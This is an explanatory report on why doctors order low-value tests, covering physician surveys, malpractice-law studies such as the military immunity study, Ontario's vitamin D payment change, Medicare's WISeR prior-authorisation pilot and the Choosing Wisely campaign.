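Unless an institution withdraws a test, individual doctors decide whether to order it. When researchers ask doctors why they order tests they consider unnecessary, most cite fear of a lawsuit, fear of missing a disease, or patients who want the test.

The ABIM Foundation's *National Physician Survey* (2014) was a telephone survey of 600 practising US doctors, conducted two years after the foundation launched the Choosing Wisely campaign. Interviewers asked whether each of nine possible causes was "a reason you sometimes end up ordering an unnecessary test or procedure" in the doctor's own practice.

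| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about malpractice | 52% | 26% | 21% |
| Just to be safe | 36% | 37% | 24% |
| Wanting more information for reassurance | 30% | 39% | 29% |
| Patients insisting | 28% | 42% | 28% |
| Keeping patients happy | 23% | 40% | 36% |
| Too little time with the patient | 13% | 24% | 62% |
| Feeling that patients should decide | 13% | 34% | 52% |
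| New technology in the practice | 5% | 20% | 74% |
| Fee-for-service payment | 5% | 12% | 81% |

The ABIM Foundation's *Unnecessary Tests and Procedures In the Health Care System* (2014), which presents these results, describes a random sample from a national list of doctors but gives no response rate. Seventy-two percent of respondents thought that "the average physician" orders an unnecessary test or procedure at least once a week. Hasson, Nilsen and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical and conceptual investigation of de-implementation of low-value care*, mistakenly report this as the share who said they did so themselves.

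*Overtreatment in the United States* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 2,106 doctors from an online education network. The response rate was 70.1%, but the invited doctors had all chosen to join the network, and about half of the respondents were trainees. The survey asked for the top reasons for overuse "nationally", not in the doctor's own practice. Of the respondents, 84.7% put fear of malpractice in their top three, 59.0% put pressure from patients and 38.2% put difficulty getting earlier medical records.

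Doctors in other countries give similar answers. For *Perspectives on low-value care and barriers to de-implementation among primary care physicians* (2024), Raudasoja, Tikkinen and colleagues emailed 16,935 doctors in Austria, Finland, Greece, Italy, Japan and Sweden and asked what made it hard to reduce low-value care in their own practice. Of those who replied, 85% rated patients' expectations as a barrier of moderate or major importance, 81% said the same of fear of medical error, and 81% of lack of time. Only 10.2% replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

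### Fear of missing a disease

Doctors who miss a cancer may have to face the patient, colleagues and perhaps a court, but they seldom hear any more about a needless scan they ordered. In the survey by Raudasoja and colleagues, 79% of respondents rated fear of underdiagnosis or undertreatment as a moderate or major barrier.

This fear can make a useless test seem worthwhile. In the earlier example, doctors treated only when the chance of disease was above 30%, so a positive result that raised it to 25% changed nothing. Suppose a doctor's own dread of missing a case doubles the apparent gain from treating an ill patient from 7 units to 14, while the loss from treating a healthy one stays at 3. The treatment threshold falls to 3 / (3 + 14), or about 18%, so the doctor now treats everyone who tests positive. The test looks useful to that doctor, but by the original values it leaves patients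 slightly worse off on average.

Roczniewska, Augustsson and colleagues (2025), in *Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision*, examined whether such worry influenced 593 Swedish primary care doctors. The doctors each read six invented cases in which new guidelines advised against a practice, then rated how likely they were to provide it anyway, from 0% to 100%. Ratings were 3.6 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of worry about missing a serious illness. This difference is modest and may reflect other differences between anxious and calm doctors.

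The same survey included an open question about what would help healthcare stop using ineffective practices. Augustsson Öfverström, Ingvarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-suggested strategies for deimplementing low-value care in Swedish primary care*, analysed the 441 usable answers. One proposal was for the authorities to judge harm from overdiagnosis the same way as harm from underdiagnosis. The survey has no response rate, because the researchers recruited doctors through a newsletter, a Facebook group and advertising. Its respondents may also care more about low-value care than most doctors do.

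### Patients who want a test

The ABIM Foundation asked doctors what they would do if a patient insisted on a test the doctors knew was unnecessary. Fifty-three percent said they would order it, most of them after advising against it, and 40% said they would refuse. In *Low-Value Clinical Practices*, 15.1% of 370 Spanish surgeons and anaesthetists admitted doing something unnecessary at least weekly because of pressure from patients.

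The Swedish experiment provides better evidence that requests matter, because Roczniewska and colleagues varied them at random. A strong request raised the rated likelihood of providing the practice by 14 points overall. It had no effect when the practice would take much of the doctor's time, but added 29 points when it would not. Many blood tests take little of the doctor's time, since ordering one can be quicker than explaining why it isn't needed.

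In *Why do they do it?*, Ingvarsson, Augustsson and colleagues (2020) heard much the same in focus groups with 31 doctors at six Stockholm clinics. They chose clinics that ordered unusually many or few of three blood tests that experts considered of low value. One doctor said that some patients rejected a diagnosis made without laboratory tests, and that it was "always much easier to accommodate the patient". Patients who were refused a test could also go to another doctor. Some doctors ordered tests for anxious patients who had not asked for any, hoping that a normal result would calm them. The trials of reassurance described earlier give little support to that hope.

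Patients may be easier to dissuade than these accounts suggest. In *Perceptions of the usefulness of Choosing Wisely among general practitioners in Norway*, 42% of 900 doctors received requests every day that they considered unnecessary, but 55% said that they and the patient often agreed not to go ahead. *Subtle Differences in Physician Communication and Substantial Impacts on Patient Decision‐Making* describes an experiment in which people considered whether to accept a low-value CT scan. They were more willing to have the scan if the doctor explicitly recommended it, while information about benefits and risks deterred more than half of them at various stages. Although the decisions were imagined, the results suggest that doctors create some of the demand they describe.

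### Habit, guidelines and the lack of an alternative

Doctors do not reconsider every test each time they order it. A participant in one of the Stockholm focus groups asked how anyone could know "what is a habit and what is something that I ought to question". Hasson and colleagues explain that familiar surroundings trigger habits, and few cues prompt doctors to do something else. In Stockholm, for example, a local guideline still included AST, a liver test on the experts' list, and the clinics' ordering system had preset test choices. Hospital specialists could also refuse a referral until the primary care doctor had ordered the tests they wanted.

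Doctors can pick up the habit of ordering tests during training. One Swedish respondent suggested giving trainees time to talk with a supervisor straight after each visit, so that they would feel confident enough to postpone further tests. Parker and colleagues describe a study of routine tests before low-risk surgery, in which key barriers to stopping were the influence of other people and doctors' beliefs about what they could change.

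Some doctors know the advice against a test but don't trust it. Participants in Stockholm complained that specialists wrote guidelines from experience with selected patients and then expected primary care to follow them. One dismissed a guideline as a compromise designed "to avoid people getting angry". Raudasoja and colleagues found that lack of trust in the origin of recommendations was at least a moderate barrier for 10% of Finnish doctors, but for 33% to 55% in the other five countries. Advice that keeps changing, as it did for PSA screening, probably increases distrust.

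In the Swedish experiment, convincing evidence against a practice lowered the rated likelihood of providing it by 7 points, about half as much as a patient's request raised it. Such evidence also reduced the effect of a request from 19 points to 12. The doctors who answered the open question wanted guidelines to explain the evidence behind each recommendation and to include the time and money that a practice takes.

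Doctors also find it hard to offer nothing. One Stockholm participant said, "if you are to remove a habit, it is always nice to do something". Another gave the example of prescribing antidepressants for moderate depression because no psychologist was available. Doctors in Augustsson Öfverström and colleagues' study asked for alternatives without long waits or high costs. India lacked such alternatives when it banned antibody tests for tuberculosis.

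### How professions defend a contradicted practice

In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (2007), Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis studied how researchers wrote about claims that large trials had contradicted. None of the claims concerned a test, but tests can be defended in the same ways. Two observational studies from 1993 had linked vitamin E to an about 40% lower risk of heart disease. A large randomised trial published in 2000 found no benefit. Of the papers that cited the 1993 studies and took a position on vitamin E, 77% were favourable in 1997, 57% in 2001 and 50% in 2005.

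The last figure overstates the support that remained. Papers that cite the original studies are more likely to support them, and only six of 29 papers from 2005 that cited the contradicting trial were favourable. Total citations had also fallen sharply. Tatsioni and colleagues sampled one in three of the citing papers from 1997 but all of those from 2005. Scaling up the 1997 sample gives about 120 favourable papers that year, compared with 28 in 2005. Many researchers who stopped believing in vitamin E probably stopped citing the studies.

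The remaining support came mainly from specialist journals. Of the 60 favourable papers from 2001 and 2005, 50 did not cite the trial. Papers favouring beta-carotene for preventing cancer ignored the contradicting trials even more often. Ten years after those trials, 10 of 16 papers citing an influential early review were still favourable, and nine of those 10 cited none of the trials. The claim that oestrogen prevents dementia was contradicted more recently, and about half of its supporters cited the contradicting trial and argued with it.

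Prasad and Ioannidis describe a more active defence, which is to criticise the trial that contradicts the practice. In 2007 the COURAGE trial found that routine stenting was no better than good drug treatment alone for people with stable angina (chest pain that follows a predictable pattern). Stenting fell by 13% within a month but was back at its old level by 2010. Critics objected that the trial was too small, had selected unusual patients and had let too many of them switch from drugs alone to stenting.

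A later trial, FAME 2, used a measurement of blood flow to choose which arteries to stent. Patients with stents needed fewer further procedures but did not have fewer heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart disease. Prasad and Ioannidis calculate that doctors placed ten stents to avoid one later procedure in FAME 2, compared with 12 in COURAGE, so the benefit was only slightly larger. They argue that defenders often revive a practice by switching to a lesser outcome, a favourable subgroup or a weak comparison treatment. They admit that their own opinions may be biased and that a lesser outcome can matter to patients. Avoiding a second procedure is a benefit, though a smaller one than many patients may expect from a stent.

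### When the defenders may be right

The best argument for a contradicted test is that a trial measures an average effect, so it can miss a benefit to some patients. In the earlier calculation, a trial of a test that helped only one patient in 20 needed about 28,000 patients in each group, nearly three times as many as the cataract trial had.

If defenders can identify these patients in advance, they have a strong case for a further trial, which would need only about 200 such patients in each group. If they can't, doctors cannot test only the people who would benefit, so testing everyone would make sense only if the small average benefit exceeded the costs and harms. If the true average effect is zero, any benefit to some patients must be offset by harm to others.

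One Stockholm doctor made a version of this argument, saying the clinic needed to order two of the blood tests more often because tuberculosis and vitamin D deficiency were more common among its patients. This could be correct, since a test that is useless when patients have a 10% chance of disease may be useful when they have a 20% chance. The clinic could check by counting how often the results changed treatment.

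Defenders of vitamin E argued that the trials might have used the wrong dose or the synthetic form, started after the disease was too advanced, or ended too soon. Tatsioni and colleagues accept that some or even many of these objections may be valid. But they found that the defenders' papers cited almost every possible kind of bias and difference between studies, which is also what one would expect from people determined to keep a belief. An objection deserves more weight if its supporters specify what result would make them give it up.

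### Why doctors may overstate lawsuits and understate income

In the ABIM Foundation's survey, only 5% of doctors called fee-for-service payment a major reason for their own unnecessary orders, yet 61% thought that changing the financial rewards for ordering tests and procedures would be an effective way to reduce unnecessary ones. Similarly, only 9.2% of Lyu and colleagues' respondents put doctors' financial security among the top three causes of overuse, but 70.8% believed that doctors are more likely to perform unnecessary procedures when they profit from them.

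These answers may be partly consistent. In Lyu's sample, 64.5% of doctors received only a salary, so an extra test would not have directly raised their pay. But doctors also judge themselves more kindly than they judge their colleagues. In the six-country survey, 85% saw overdiagnosis as a problem in their country's healthcare, and 52% in their own practice.

Professional bodies may also overlook their own members' financial incentives. KFF Health News reported that several medical societies left lucrative procedures such as stents and spinal fusion off their Choosing Wisely lists, while naming procedures that earned money for other specialties.

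An experiment can show whether money influences doctors without asking them to admit it. In hypothetical cases, primary care doctors in Sweden, where most are salaried, were 11 percentage points more likely to provide a practice that cost their clinic little than one that cost it a lot. This shows that doctors respond to a clinic's budget, but not how they respond to their own income.

Doctors may overstate their fear of lawsuits, because it lets them blame the law rather than themselves. Lyu and colleagues cite research in which only 2% to 3% of patients harmed by negligence sued, and note that paid claims had fallen by nearly half in a decade. The fear may still be sincere, since even an unlikely lawsuit can be frightening. But a doctor who names malpractice as the reason for a scan might have ordered it anyway for fear of missing a tumour. Surveys cannot separate the two motives, but studies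 of changes in malpractice law can at least measure whether testing falls when legal risk falls.

Surveys also count every doctor equally, although some order far more needless care than others. In *Primary Care Physician Characteristics and Low-Value Care Provision in Japan*, 10% of doctors provided nearly half of the low-value services. The most common reasons in a survey therefore might not explain most of the unnecessary tests, even if every doctor answered honestly.

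## What happened when malpractice law or payment changed

A change in malpractice law or payment can show whether income or fear of lawsuits affects what doctors order, because it alters one pressure while the doctors and their patients stay much the same. If defensive medicine (care ordered to lower the risk of a lawsuit) explains a lot of testing, doctors should test less when patients lose the right to sue. If payment explains it, testing should fall when an insurer stops paying for it.

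### Military patients who could not sue

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the US Military Health System, which insures active-duty personnel and their families. During the study period, 2003 to 2013, active-duty patients could not sue over care from military doctors in a hospital on a base, but their spouses could sue over care in the same hospital. Anyone could sue over care in a civilian hospital.

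| | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty patient | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member | Can sue | Can sue |

Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides the law, so a gap between active-duty patients in the two could have other causes. Frakes and Gruber therefore measured the same gap among family members, who could sue in both places, and subtracted it. The remainder should be the effect of immunity, provided that nothing else about military hospitals affects active-duty patients differently from their families.

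Patients might also choose their hospital according to how ill they are, so the study used the closure of 15 military hospitals, which forced some patients into civilian care. After a closure, people living nearby were 23% less likely to have their inpatient care in a military hospital. Treatment of active-duty patients became about 3% to 4% more intensive relative to treatment of family members, as would be expected if doctors do more for patients who can sue.

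Overall, immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Frakes and Gruber call this evidence "suggestive", and the size of the effect varies in their online appendix. Among patients with urgent conditions, who have little chance to choose a hospital, the estimated reductions range from about 2% to 4%. When the sample includes children and older people, they range from about 4% to 13%, depending on the method. Every estimate shows a reduction, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

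Testing fell by more than spending. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the working paper that preceded the published article, reports that patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing. The tests included electrocardiograms, X-rays, CT and MRI scans and endoscopies, but not tests during childbirth. Because this figure comes from the earlier version of the study, it is best read as roughly a fifth.

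A fifth is a large effect for a single cause. But doctors with no fear of a lawsuit still ordered about four-fifths as many tests, so the law cannot be the main reason for testing in these hospitals. The effect on total costs is smaller still. In *Medical Liability Immunity Reduces Defensive Medicine, Costs by 5%*, LaPointe notes that Tom Price, a former US health secretary, had put defensive medicine at as much as 26% of health spending. In *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, the researchers describe the impact on US spending as limited.

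Two features of the military system make the study's results hard to generalise. NBER notes that military doctors are more likely than others to be paid a salary, which does not rise when they order an extra scan, and that active-duty patients are unusually healthy. Only 0.47% of the patients in the study died within 90 days of admission. Deaths and readmissions among such patients are a fair check for immediate harm, but they would not reveal a missed cancer found three years later.

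Congress weakened the immunity in late 2019 by letting service members file malpractice claims with the Defense Department, which decides them through an administrative process set out in federal regulations (eCFR) instead of in court. By mid-2024 the services had received 597 claims and approved 20, according to *Military Services Approving Roughly 3% of Malpractice Claims from Service Members* (2024). A claim against the department with a 3% chance of success threatens a doctor much less than a lawsuit does, so the change may not have restored much testing.

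### Caps on damages

No US state has granted doctors immunity from malpractice suits. The most common reform researchers have studied is a cap on noneconomic damages, which limits what a court can award for pain and suffering but not for lost wages or medical bills.

Nine states adopted caps on malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. A difference-in-differences study used Medicare records from 1999 to 2013 to compare how 36,647 doctors in those states and 39,154 in 20 states without caps managed patients with possible coronary artery disease. A doctor can investigate this with a stress test or go straight to an angiogram, which is more invasive. After the caps, doctors in the nine states became 24% less likely to start with an angiogram, compared with the other doctors. They also sent 21% fewer patients for an angiogram after a stress test and referred 23% fewer for a stent or bypass.

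The total number of patients they tested did not change. The estimated fall was 0.05%, with a margin of error from 8% fewer to 8% more, so a modest effect is possible but not one like the military result. Stress tests appear to have replaced some angiograms, although the 8% rise in stress testing could be chance. Doctors who felt safer from lawsuits seem to have accepted more doubt about a diagnosis before turning to an invasive procedure, which may well benefit patients.

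Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform and found no consistent effect on diagnostic tests. Moghtaderi and colleagues (2019) found that Medicare spending on imaging rose after states adopted caps on damages. Li and colleagues (2016) found that doctors ordered fewer X-rays at office visits after caps and some other reforms. Ellenbogen and colleagues (2024) found no effect on testing from a cap in one state.

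Waxman and colleagues (2014) also found no effect on testing after Georgia, South Carolina and Texas raised the standard of negligence that patients must prove in cases about emergency care. The higher standard makes cases harder to win, which is closer to immunity than a cap on damages is, so this result is stronger evidence against the idea that legal reform reduces testing. Charges per visit fell in Georgia but not in the other two states.

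Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that a study may fail to find an effect only because it was too imprecise. States also tend to pass several reforms together, and most of the studies predate newer statistical methods for handling laws that take effect at different times. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would benefit from fewer lawsuits, paid for the review, but this is little reason to doubt its conclusion on tests, because that conclusion does not favor hospitals.

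The same review also found that, in most studies with a causal design, caps reduced the malpractice risk doctors face, as well as the use of stents, bypass operations and antibiotic prescriptions. Patients mostly fared no worse, but one study found more deaths from medical and surgical complications, and another found more safety incidents in hospital. Surprisingly, testing, the usual example of defensive medicine, responds to caps less predictably than treatment does.

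### Why immunity and a cap might act differently

A cap on malpractice awards reduces the amount owed when a doctor loses a lawsuit, but the doctor's insurer pays most of that amount. Figures in Courtemanche and Garuccio indicate that 31% of US doctors have faced a malpractice suit at some point and that over 70% of suits end without any payment. In those cases the doctor still loses time, reputation and sleep. A cap prevents these losses only indirectly, by making some cases not worth a lawyer's effort, whereas immunity prevents the lawsuit itself.

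A small reduction in fear may also have no effect on a given test, because ordering is a yes-or-no decision. In the earlier example, a doctor who dreaded missing a case valued treating an ill patient at 14 units instead of 7, and therefore acted on a positive result that raised the chance of disease to only 25%. Suppose the extra 7 units come entirely from fear of a lawsuit. Immunity removes all 7, so the treatment threshold returns to 30% and the test no longer changes the decision. If a cap removes a fifth of them, the threshold rises from about 18% to about 19%, which is still below 25%, and the doctor keeps ordering the test. The fear would have to shrink by about 71% before the doctor stopped. Doctors' thresholds vary, so a cap should change a few doctors' decisions, but the effect could easily be too small to measure.

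Payment may also matter. A doctor in private practice who stops worrying about lawsuits may still earn a fee from the scan, an incentive that a salaried military doctor doesn't have. Caps on damages also tend to attract doctors to a state, and more doctors may order more tests.

LaPointe, however, reports that immunity had a stronger effect in states without caps. This would make sense if caps had already removed some defensive medicine in the other states. Frakes and Gruber wrote that caps "may take us part of the way". They preferred a "safe harbor", a rule protecting doctors who follow an approved guideline, but warned that a guideline based on current practice would include existing defensive medicine. If the guideline reflected the habits of doctors who order too many tests, it could even encourage doctors who order few to order more.

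The studies are reasonably consistent with each other if legal fear causes a moderate share of testing and the reforms states have passed relieve only a little of that fear. They do not support the hope that a cap would make doctors abandon a routine test.

### When Ontario stopped paying for vitamin D tests

Payment changes have produced much larger falls in testing. *Comparison of Payment Changes and Choosing Wisely Recommendations* (Henderson, Bouck and colleagues, 2020) examined the use of two blood tests in the records of 54 million adults under 65. The records came from Ontario's public insurance plan, the US system for military veterans, and US employer-provided insurance.

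Ontario doctors eagerly adopted vitamin D testing for people with no condition that called for it, and the total number of vitamin D tests in the province grew 24-fold between 2004 and 2009. In February 2010 an advisory committee recommended against testing people at average risk. In December 2010 the public plan stopped paying laboratories for such tests, though it still covered patients with conditions such as kidney disease or poor absorption of food. Laboratories stopped processing the uncovered tests.

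In January 2010, about 2.2 of every 100 visits to a primary care doctor led to a low-value vitamin D test within 30 days. A year later the figure was 92.7% lower. This slightly overstates the payment rule's effect, because testing had begun to fall before December 2010, after the committee's advice and the announcement of the change. Comparing November 2011 with November 2010 removes some of that earlier decline and gives a fall of 67.2%. Either way, the effect was very large and appeared within weeks.

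The two American systems made no such change, so they provide a rough comparison. All three began at nearly the same rate.

| System | Tests per 100 visits, early 2010 | Tests per 100 visits, 2014–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 2.17 | 0.61 | Down 72% |
| US veterans | 2.25 | 4.36 | Up 94% |
| US employer insurance | 2.07 | 2.40 | Up 16% |

Later, doctors' societies in both countries advised against the same test as part of the Choosing Wisely campaign, in February 2013 in the United States and October 2014 in Canada. In Henderson and colleagues' interrupted time series, vitamin D testing was then 4.5% below the expected level in Ontario, 13.8% below it among veterans and 14.0% below it among people with employer insurance. Testing among veterans still grew, but by 8% a year instead of 17%. Ontario's figure is smaller partly because its payment rule had already left little testing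 to remove.

The other test measured T3, a thyroid hormone, in patients already diagnosed with an underactive thyroid. A different blood test is better for monitoring them. The societies advised against T3 testing too, but no payer stopped covering it. Use stayed level in Ontario (up 0.3%) and among veterans (up 0.7%), changes small enough to be due to chance, and rose by 3.0% under employer insurance. Two of the researchers had ties to Choosing Wisely, so they had no obvious motive to make its recommendations look weak.

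The study may overstate the fall in low-value vitamin D testing. It used recorded diagnoses to decide which tests were low-value, so the fall would look larger than it was if Ontario doctors changed the diagnoses they recorded to get tests covered. Claims data would also miss tests that patients paid for themselves. But these errors would have to be very large to account for a fall of this size, especially while testing of American veterans was doubling.

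More seriously, the fall did not hold completely. After the initial drop, low-value testing in Ontario grew by about 30% a year, slowing to 25% after the Canadian advice. It grew from a very low base, and the 2014–15 rate was still far below the old one. But at 25% a year, testing would return to its early 2010 level in about six years, so payment rules, like advice, seem to need upkeep.

### Coverage decisions and fixed budgets

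Arthroscopic surgery for arthritis of the knee is a treatment, not a test, but its history lets us compare the effect of a trial with that of a payment decision. Surgeons used to rinse out the joint and trim damaged tissue through small cuts. In 2002 a randomised trial found that this worked no better than a sham operation. *De-adopting Low-Value Care* (Powers, Jain and Shrank, 2020) reports that the rate in Florida fell from 12 operations per 100,000 adults in 2001 to 10.5 in 2003. Medicare announced in 2003 that it would stop paying for the operation and made the decision formal in 2004. By 2005 the rate had fallen to 8.

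Use fell more after Medicare's decision (24%) than before it (12%), but the evidence that the payment change caused the decline is weaker here than in Ontario. Use was already dropping, there was no comparison group, and news of the trial was still spreading. Medicare's decision also applied only to its own patients, mostly people over 65, while the rate covered all adults. That could explain why two-thirds of the operations continued, since one insurer among many has much less leverage than a single public plan that pays for nearly everybody.

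Another of their examples suggests that a change in payment isn't always necessary. Vertebroplasty, the injection of cement into a fractured bone of the spine, worked no better than sham procedures in two trials published in 2009. Its use in Florida hardly changed until the orthopaedic surgeons' academy advised against it in 2010, then fell by about 30% in two years. Use by interventional radiologists, whose own society had given no such advice, did not change. Powers and colleagues still argue for more use of financial levers. All three held jobs or shares in health insurance companies, which save money when they refuse to pay, and this is a possible source of bias in their ranking of payment above persuasion.

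An insurer can also change how it pays instead of what it pays for. Private Medicare Advantage plans receive a fixed sum for each member, rather than a fee for each service, and keep what they do not spend. If fees were the main cause of needless care, these plans should provide much less of it.

People in Medicare Advantage do not appear to receive less low-value care than people in traditional Medicare. Park, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in Use of Low-Value Care*, compared 11,677 people in traditional Medicare with 5,164 in Medicare Advantage, using a national survey from 2006 to 2015. They weighted the two groups to match on age, income, health and other characteristics. For most of 13 low-value services, including cancer screening in old age and scans for back pain or headache, use did not differ significantly between the groups. Use of most of the services also did not fall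 over the ten years. The sample was small compared with those in studies of insurance claims, so the study could have missed modest differences. It also left out tests before surgery, which a plan might have reduced more successfully by requiring advance approval.

In the veterans' system, too, neither hospitals nor doctors earn anything extra from a blood test. Yet it had the highest rate of low-value vitamin D testing of the three systems, and the lowest rate of T3 testing. Henderson and colleagues suspect that incomplete diagnosis records inflated its vitamin D figure. Even so, a fixed budget evidently does not eliminate a particular test by itself. It gives the organisation a reason to save money somewhere, but a cheap blood test is unlikely to be cut first. Refusing to pay laboratories for a test targets that test far more specifically.

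### Medicare's WISeR programme

Prior authorisation is a compromise between paying for everything and refusing to pay. The doctor must ask the insurer for permission first, and the insurer grants it if the patient meets its criteria. Private plans use prior authorisation widely, but traditional Medicare had required it for only a short list of services.

That changed in January 2026 with a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. It covers more than a dozen services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Most are treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators, so WISeR is evidence about prior authorisation more than about tests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains in its call for applicants that it chose companies with experience of prior authorisation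 for other insurers. It invited them to use AI in their reviews. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that doctors receive the same fee as before for an approved service.

The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, which gives them a reason to refuse requests. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, lists the safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and poor scores on quality measures reduce its pay.

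In the first months, between January and March, the agency warned four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the limit was three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all, and the Ohio company missed an extended deadline to open its online portal. The New Jersey company accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while the Arizona company blamed a rushed start.

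Approval took 15 to 20 days under WISeR at the University of Washington's medical system, according to figures published by Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Before WISeR, urgent requests took one day and standard ones three. Cantwell, a Democrat, is a critic of the programme, but the figures come from the hospitals and fit the agency's own complaints. Doctors and patients interviewed by Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, called the experience "horrendous". But a medical officer at Cohere Health, one of the companies, told the Washington Post that most approved requests get an answer the same day, a claim repeated in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

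The most informative numbers come from Texas. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, and 84% after a physician reviewed the rest, so more than half of the initial refusals were reversed. Some of these may have been good requests with bad paperwork, the explanation the agency and the companies prefer, and such refusals should become less common as doctors learn the forms. The approval rate doesn't show how much of the care in the final 16% was low-value and how much was useful, and it leaves out every patient whose doctor decided not to bother asking.

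Evidence of harm is also incomplete. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) draws on about 1,000 pages of Medicare records to describe widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. Cohen writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued to obtain the records. Hanson read the agency's letters to the companies, released in the same lawsuit, and concluded that they do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

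Finding out whether WISeR reduces low-value care will require comparing the six states with similar states outside the pilot. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* provides a baseline, with an analysis of claims for these services from 2019 to 2025. From June 2026, the programme let doctors with an approval rate of at least 80% skip the approval process for a year, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*, a notice from the Washington contractor. This should spare careful doctors some paperwork, though a doctor could earn the exemption and then become less careful.

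WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031, but it may not last long enough for a full evaluation. In July, a Senate bid to take up a repeal failed 46 to 50 in a party-line vote (Olsen 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*), and Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

### When a payment ban stops useful tests

A payment rule applies to categories of patients, and some people in any category will need the test. Ontario tried to protect them by continuing to pay for vitamin D tests for patients with listed conditions. This protection fails if doctors don't recognise and record the exception, perhaps because they have heard only that the province no longer covers the tests, or if a patient's reason for testing is not on the list.

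How much this matters depends on what the test costs and how many of the tested patients would benefit. The test with 75% sensitivity described earlier was useless for patients with a 10% chance of disease but worth 0.45 units, before costs, for those with a 20% chance. Suppose an insurer cannot tell the two groups apart and stops paying for the test in both. If the test's cost and harms total 0.3 units, the ban does more good than harm unless over two-thirds of the patients are at the higher risk. If they total only 0.05 units, as they might for a cheap blood test, the ban does more harm than good once more than about one patient in nine is at the higher risk. Outright bans are therefore better suited to expensive or risky tests, and banning a cheap, low-risk test requires strong evidence that hardly anybody benefits.

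For vitamin D that evidence was good, but it remains unknown whether the ban also reduced necessary testing, which Henderson and colleagues did not examine. They acknowledge that a payment ban may be too blunt when the need for a test depends on a patient's full medical picture. Powers and colleagues would reserve bans for practices that remain common despite overwhelming evidence against them, and use prior authorisation where doctors need to argue for an exception. Reviewing exceptions can cause delays, as it has under WISeR, at least when the reviewer is slow.

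In 2015 Alberta began to require a special form for vitamin D tests. Doctors with a good reason could still order the test by filling in the form, but testing fell by more than 90%, about as much as under Ontario's payment rule. The province could use its own records to check whether the remaining tests went to the patients who needed them, by comparing test rates before and after 2015 among people with kidney disease or other qualifying conditions.

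## Evaluations of the Choosing Wisely campaign

Choosing Wisely, the best-known campaign against low-value care, relied on persuasion, whereas Ontario's public insurer cut vitamin D testing by refusing to pay for it. The ABIM Foundation, an offshoot of the board that certifies American specialists in internal medicine, invited medical societies to name tests and treatments that doctors and patients should question. The foundation hoped that doctors and patients would then discuss whether the patient needed them.

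### Lists written by doctors

From 2009 the ABIM Foundation funded a pilot in which volunteers from three primary care specialties drew up "top five" lists of changes to make in their own practice. *Communicating information about "what not to do" to consumers* describes a 2010 article in which Howard Brody called on doctors' groups to name their five worst causes of waste. The full campaign began in April 2012 with nine societies and 45 items, and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports led the effort to inform patients. According to the foundation's closing page for the campaign, *Choosing Wisely*, more than 80 societies had made over 700 recommendations by the time it ended in 2023, and more than two dozen other countries had similar campaigns.

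Each society used its own method to choose items, but every item had to be a service its members controlled. A typical item advises against scans for low back pain unless the patient has warning signs of a serious condition. Ishani Ganguli and colleagues analysed all 626 US recommendations made by March 2021. Healio's *Low-value services within Choosing Wisely often revenue neutral for recommending societies* (2022) reports that 27% of these concerned imaging and 25% laboratory tests.

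The founders wanted to change conversations first and the volume of care second. Chernew and Wolfson (2017), in *Professionalism And Choosing Wisely*, explain that American health reform was then bogged down in talk of "rationing" and "death panels". The campaign therefore stressed safety and quality, and left decisions to doctors and patients. Daniel Wolfson, who helped run the ABIM Foundation, wrote in its *Response to New England Journal of Medicine Choosing Wisely Article* that the goal had "never solely been about cost reduction".

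The foundation has since turned to a programme on trust in health care. It no longer maintains the central list and encourages societies to publish their own. ASCP (2024), the American pathologists' society, took over its own list and invited new proposals under a different name. PALTmed (2025), a society for long-term care, still uses the Choosing Wisely name. Australia's campaign has also closed, but *Equity in Choosing Wisely and beyond* describes other campaigns as thriving.

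### Awareness and conversation

Five years after the launch, most American doctors did not recognise the campaign's name. In the foundation's telephone surveys, 21% of doctors had heard of it in 2014 and 25% in 2017. Caffrey (2017) reports in *Choosing Wisely Brings Lots of Energy, but No Growth in Awareness* that the figures rose to 39% and 42% once interviewers described the campaign. Chance could explain the small increases between the two years. The exact figures are unreliable because only 5.3% of the doctors approached in 2017 took part. Still, they do not support the foundation's statement in *Celebrating 10 Years of Choosing Wisely* that awareness "grew steadily year by year".

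Some groups of doctors knew the campaign much better. At Atrius Health, a medical group in Massachusetts, 47% of primary care doctors and 37% of specialists had heard of it by January 2014, according to *Choosing Wisely campaign builds momentum* (2016). In the Norwegian survey of 900 general practitioners described earlier, 81% knew the local campaign, and 82% of those found it at least somewhat useful. The survey's response rate was 18%, so it probably attracted doctors who already cared about overuse.

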